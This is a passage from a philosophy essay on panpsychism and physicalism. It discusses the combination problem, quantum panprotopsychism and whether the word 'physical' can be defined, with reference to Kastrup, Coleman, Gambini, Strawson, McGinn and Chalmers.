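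Kastrup, in *The Universe in Consciousness*, describes living things as dissociated "alters" of one cosmic consciousness. In psychiatry, alters are the apparently separate personalities of a single patient. If such patients really contain several subjects, then a mind can divide, but nobody has shown that minds can combine. A patient also has a brain whose parts can lose contact with one another, and the comparison leaves unclear what would play the brain's role in a cosmic mind. Kastrup is also an idealist who thinks the inanimate world is how cosmic thoughts look from outside, so panpsychists who want an independent physical world can't simply adopt his solution.

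### Qualities that nobody experiences

Panprotopsychists can avoid James's argument by denying that there are small subjects to combine. Coleman defends a version called panqualityism in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*. On this view, matter is ultimately made of qualities like the redness we see, except that nobody experiences them. They become part of an experience only when something is aware of them.

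Panqualityists must still explain what awareness is. Coleman explains it by the role that a quality plays in a system such as a brain. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of a brain in which qualities play that role and nobody is aware of anything, just as we can conceive of a physical duplicate of the cook who feels no pain. Physicalists may add that if the right role is enough to turn an unexperienced quality into an experience, the special qualities might not be needed. Panqualityism is also easier to accept for colours than for pains, because an unseen redness makes some sense, but a pain that nobody feels hardly seems to be a pain.

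### Entangled minds

The most ambitious recent proposals appeal to quantum entanglement. Two entangled particles can have a total spin of exactly zero although neither has a definite spin of its own in any direction. The properties of the parts therefore don't determine those of the whole. The whole also has many more possible states. Describing ten separate particles of this kind takes 20 numbers, two for each, but describing ten entangled ones can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

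In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) argue that James's difficulty arises from the assumptions of classical physics. They attribute an inner, phenomenal aspect to quantum states and events. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, Gambini (2025) calls simple quantum systems "proto-subjects" and proposes that when two become entangled, they merge into one and lose their separate identities. A hundred feelings would not need to be added together, because they would no longer be separate. As in Tononi's theory, the large subject replaces the small ones, but here the merging is already part of physics.

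The proposal requires entanglement that lasts in the brain and influences the firing of neurons. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in nerve cells would disappear within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second. Gambini relies on the physicist Matthew Fisher's suggestion that clusters of calcium phosphate called Posner molecules could protect entangled states for much longer. Gambini acknowledges that his view depends on experimenters finding such states.

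Even if small minds do merge, the merged subject needs a boundary. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) notes that interactions usually lead to entanglement, so the cook's brain should also become entangled with the air and the pan. In Gambini's account, a subject lasts until an event, such as a measurement, ends the relevant state. But some interpretations of quantum mechanics include no such events, and in those interpretations the whole universe may be one entangled system, which leads back to cosmopsychism.

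Gambini also suggests that experience helps select which neurons fire, and that richer perceptions therefore gave animals an evolutionary advantage. This seems possible because quantum mechanics fixes only the probabilities of such events. But if experience never changes those probabilities, it is unclear how it could make animals more likely to survive. If it does change them, quantum mechanics is wrong about brains, and experiments should be able to detect the difference.

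Entanglement suggests how many things could become one, which is the part of the problem that James thought hopeless. It is less helpful for explaining qualities. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* (2024) addresses how small qualities yield large ones, and the vast number of possible entangled states allows plenty of variety. But a list of 1,024 numbers doesn't explain why one state should feel like a burn and another like the smell of coffee. A physicalist who identifies experiences with brain states faces the same question.

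## Does panpsychism escape the problem of definition?

Spät complains that physicalists cannot define "the physical", but he uses the word himself. In his argument by elimination, he assumes that there are physical properties, denies that mental properties are identical with them, and concludes that all of physical reality has mental properties. If nobody knows what "physical" means, nobody can understand these claims either.

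Spät's argument has problems under several definitions of "physical" that physicalists have proposed. If "physical" means whatever a finished physics will describe, and that physics includes units of experience, then some mental properties are physical and he is wrong to deny it. If it means "not fundamentally mental", then denying that pain is physical amounts to claiming that pain is fundamentally mental, which is most of what he set out to prove. His denial is plausible if "physical" means what present physics describes, since physics textbooks do not list pain among the properties of matter, but he rejects that definition.

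He could reply that critics may use their opponents' word to show that it has no clear meaning. This fairly defends his complaint, but his conclusion about physical reality is his own view, so he has to explain it.

### A dilemma for everyone

Firt and colleagues argue that Hempel's dilemma is not a problem only for physicalists. They think it arises for any theory that is open to change and explains what we observe by a "deep structure" underneath it.

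They illustrate deep structure with a distinction that Einstein drew in 1919. Thermodynamics starts from general facts about what people observe, such as the fact that nobody has ever seen a perpetual-motion machine. The kinetic theory of gases explains such facts by positing a deep structure, the motion of molecules that people can't see. Scientists have often replaced theories of this second kind, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. The present theory is therefore probably false in some respects, and nobody knows what its successor will contain.

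Dualists need a theory of matter, a theory of mind and an account of how the two are connected. Firt and colleagues think the dilemma applies to all three. Dualists could avoid it in their theory of mind by treating the mind as a "black box" and not explaining how it works, but Firt and colleagues consider such a theory too poor to be worth examining. If dualists do explain how a non-physical mind works, they may have to revise the explanation. Present dualist theories also predict nothing that other theories don't, which suggests to Firt and colleagues that the dualist theories are very incomplete or false.

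Firt and colleagues don't discuss panpsychism, but it seems to meet both conditions. Panpsychists explain the cook's pain by the experiences of particles, which nobody can observe, and they would have to revise their theory if physicists replaced particles with something more basic. So panpsychists who attribute basic experiences to electrons may well be wrong about which things have them, while those who attribute experience to whatever turns out to be basic are talking about things nobody can yet describe.

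Yet the second panpsychist is better off than a physicalist who relies on a finished physics. We already know from our own case what experience is, so we can understand "whatever is basic has experience" without knowing what is basic, just as we can understand the prediction that the next election's winner will be over forty without knowing who will win. But if "physical" just means whatever physicists end up treating as basic, then "whatever is basic is physical" is trivial, like the prediction that the winner will have whatever qualities the winner turns out to have.

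This advantage holds only if we understand "experience" without relying on a theory that may change. Firt and colleagues deny that we do, and argue that anyone who offers pain as a clear example of the mental must already assume that physicalism is false. Buzaglo replies that a clear example of one category can also belong to another. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase, for instance, is clearly biological and presumably also physical. Firt and colleagues add that even our reports of our own experiences depend on theory. Buzaglo answers that this is equally true of reports about stars and tables, which we nevertheless observe. He regards pains as facts that theories have to explain, like boiling water, not things that theories posit, like quarks.

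Buzaglo seems to be right about pain, but his defence covers only dualists who posit nothing beneath the pains and wishes we are familiar with. He concedes that the historical argument, which draws on the long record of failed theories about unobservable things, threatens dualists who posit a hidden structure. It threatens panpsychists too, because they posit experience in electrons, whereas the cook's pain is a fact to be explained. So we can understand what panpsychists claim, but that record gives us reason to doubt it.

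Buzaglo also identifies a weakness peculiar to physicalism. Physicalists want to explain minds entirely in nonmental terms, so if physicists added basic experiences to their theories, physicalism would be either false or trivial. Dualists would lose nothing, and panpsychists would welcome the change. However, future physics doesn't threaten most versions of panpsychism, partly because they make no new predictions.

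### Strawson's "real physicalism"

Strawson avoids the conflict between "physical" and "mental" by counting experience as physical from the start. He thinks "physical" names a natural kind, as "gold" does, and that we can fix its meaning by pointing to examples. Snowdon made a similar proposal using tables, chairs and stones. Strawson's examples are tables, chairs *and experiences*, and the physical is whatever general kind of thing they all are. He argues that anyone who believes everything is physical has to accept experiences as an example. He compares physicalists who contrast the mental with the physical to people who contrast cows with animals.

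Strawson calls his view "real physicalism" and contrasts it with "physicSalism", the belief that the terms of physics can in principle fully capture the nature of everything concrete. Goff rejects the same belief but calls it "physicalism". In *Can a Physicalist be a Panpsychist?* (2017), he says that standard physicalists expect physical science to give a complete account of the fundamental nature of reality, and that he isn't a physicalist because he doesn't think it can. Both are panpsychists with similar views about what physics leaves out, but only Strawson calls himself a physicalist.

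Using "physical" in this way, Strawson argues that physicalism entails panpsychism. He combines the claim that everything concrete is physical with his principle about emergence and his bet that basic things don't differ radically from one another. The word "physical" contributes only the assumption that the world contains one general kind of stuff, which rules out souls. Strawson could state that assumption directly without using the word. The rest of the argument depends mostly on the principle about emergence, which many physicalists reject, so the entailment is less surprising than it sounds.

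Strawson's definition also fails the test of whether someone undecided about the mind could use it, because its examples of physical things already include pain, which is the disputed case. A dualist would deny that a chair and a pain are the same kind of thing. Strawson can reply that he is arguing with physicalists, who already believe that they are. But an ordinary physicalist believes this as a conclusion about what pains consist of, and doesn't need to use pains to explain what "physical" means.

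Strawson admits that his use of "physical" is in one sense vacuous, since in our universe "physical stuff" amounts to "real and concrete stuff". He accepts this, writing "If it's back to Carnap, so be it." Chalmers notes in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* that Carnap had tried to dissolve the mind–body problem as a dispute about words. Strawson is happy for people to call his view "realistic monism" instead, and he even considers "?-ism".

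### Julie's discovery

McGinn, in *What is Physicalism?*, imagines that panpsychism is true and that a physicist named Julie finds evidence for it. Some particles move in ways that the known forces can't explain, so she posits a new field and writes equations for it. Other physicists confirm and refine her theory. In it, particles have measurable amounts of simple relatives of pain and anger, so that an electron might have "two hundred Julies of rage". The theory enters the textbooks as "qualia field theory".

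McGinn thinks Julie has not shown that the mind is physical. Physicists would only have added mental properties to the list of things they treat mathematically, as they once added electromagnetism without reducing it to gravitation or mechanics. A dualist could also say that physics now includes something non-physical and should change its name to "psychics". McGinn concludes that it is pointless to ask whether Julie's properties are physical until someone clarifies the question. He thinks the word "physical" mostly expresses approval.

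The definitions discussed earlier support him, because they lead to conflicting conclusions about the story. On Wilson's definition, Julie has refuted physicalism, since the new properties are fundamentally mental. On Dahan's test, she has not, because the same laws apply to billiard balls as to brains. Davies's definition seems to make the new properties physical, since Julie posits them to explain how observable things behave and they existed before there were any agents. Yet Wilson, Dahan and Davies could agree about everything Julie found.

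McGinn is right about Julie's world, but basic experiences there push particles around, so physicists can detect those experiences. Most panpsychists expect no such anomalies in our world, and physicists have found none that they need experience to explain. Julie's colleagues know that electrons have experiences and can only argue about what to call those experiences, whereas our physicalists and panpsychists disagree about whether electrons have them.

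### Is only a word left?

William James told of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James's companions argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once the companions distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers roughly defines a verbal dispute as one that arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means.

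Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. He applies the test to physicalism in *65,536 Definitions of Physicalism*, whose title counts the ways to fill in a template for defining the view. He doubts that Dowell and Wilson would have much left to dispute without the word "physical", except which of their theses matters more. He proposes separate names for the different ideas, including "naturalism" for the idea that the world is fundamentally natural and "anti-mentalism" for the idea that nothing mental is fundamental.

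The dispute between physicalists and panpsychists passes the test, because we can restate it without the word "physical". They disagree about whether any of the world's most basic features are mental, where a basic feature is one that neither consists of nor arises from anything else.

| View | Is anything mental basic? | Where does experience occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism, as most of its supporters understand it | No | Only in certain complex systems, such as brains |
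| Panpsychism | Yes | Throughout matter |
| Panprotopsychism | No, but basic things have special properties that jointly give rise to experience | Only where those properties combine in the right way |
| Dualism about souls | Yes | In souls |
| Emergentism | Not experience itself, but the law that links it to matter is basic | Only where matter has the right arrangement |

Panpsychists and believers in souls give the same answer, so to tell them apart we must also ask where experience occurs. The restatement also leaves out some things that physicalists care about. Someone who wants to deny that organisms contain Driesch's non-mental entelechies has to do so separately.

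Spät's argument can also be stated without the word "physical": mental properties exist, they neither consist of nor arise from anything non-mental, and so something mental is basic. This version is valid and doesn't require him to define the word, although physicalists and emergentists will still reject its premises. Its conclusion no longer mentions "all of physical reality", so he still needs his separate argument from degrees of mind.

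Physicalists also benefit from the change. Spät can't accuse them of saying nothing when they deny that anything mental is basic, because panpsychists reject their denial. Hempel's dilemma becomes the more ordinary problem that nobody knows what the basic features of the world will turn out to be. We can still understand the claim that none of them is an experience.

The other objections mostly remain. Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary still raise the question of whether a description that leaves out what experience is like can settle the facts about experience. Panpsychists still have to explain how many small experiences could make up the cook's pain, and everyone has to explain how that pain moves her hand.

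The problem of meaning also remains, since the restated question depends on the word "mental". That question separates physicalists from panpsychists only if "mental" means experience rather than information processing, which Spät sometimes suggests it means. Even then, Dove and Elpidorou's worry about unfamiliar experiences still applies.

### Does anyone need a definition?

Davies says that the lack of a non-circular definition of "physical" is not the issue, because we come to understand many words without one. A child learns "red" from strawberries and fire engines. One reviewer of the paper by Firt and colleagues made a similar point about squares, which people recognize without any theory of squareness. Firt and colleagues answered that the mathematician David Hilbert's axioms greatly enriched the notions of Euclidean geometry. That is true, but people understood squares well enough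 to make square tables long before Hilbert.

Davies still thinks philosophers have to explain the word better than they have, because otherwise the debate has no secure basis. One reason to agree is that physicalism is a thesis about everything, so it needs a clear boundary wherever a doubtful case might turn up. If I say that my front door is red, it doesn't matter that some shades lie between red and orange, but if I say that everything in my house is red, one orange-red cushion may decide whether I am right.

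But "physical" doesn't need a clear boundary everywhere. A rough understanding from examples is enough for the dispute between physicalists and people who believe in souls. Whatever "physical" means exactly, most people would agree that it doesn't cover a soul with no location that outlives the body. Similarly, someone who says that everything in a drawer is metal needn't define "metal" if the drawer contains only steel spoons and a wooden ruler.

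It isn't enough for the dispute with panpsychists, because an experience that belongs to an electron, and perhaps *is* its charge, is a very doubtful case. Physicalists who want to contradict panpsychists therefore have to stipulate whether such an experience counts as physical, as Wilson does, or use the restated question instead.

Physicalists could also make narrower claims. Firt and colleagues point out that "heat is caloric" has a definite meaning, although it is false, because it belongs to a particular theory. "Heat is physical" belongs to no particular theory, so its meaning is open. A physicalist can likewise claim that pain is a particular process in the nerves, which scientists can investigate without defining "physical". But nobody could write out such a claim for every kind of thing in the world, so this strategy gives up the general thesis that everything is physical.

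The word can still matter for other reasons. Chalmers observes that calling something "torture" or "terrorism" can change people's attitudes to it. If McGinn is right that "physical" is a term of approval, panpsychists gain respectability by calling themselves physicalists, and their opponents have a motive to refuse them the name. Adams (2013), in *Consciousness, Physicalism, and Panpsychism*, suggests a further reason not to give the word too much importance. If we define the physical by what physics covers, it may be partly a cultural category, because physics is a human activity. Adams, who is sympathetic to panpsychism, is therefore willing to ask, without insisting on a label, whether experience could be the inner nature of electric charge.

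Like physicalists, panpsychists make a claim about everything, or at least everything basic, so they need a clear boundary for "experience". It is doubtful whether the term applies to the electron, one of the basic things their claim covers.
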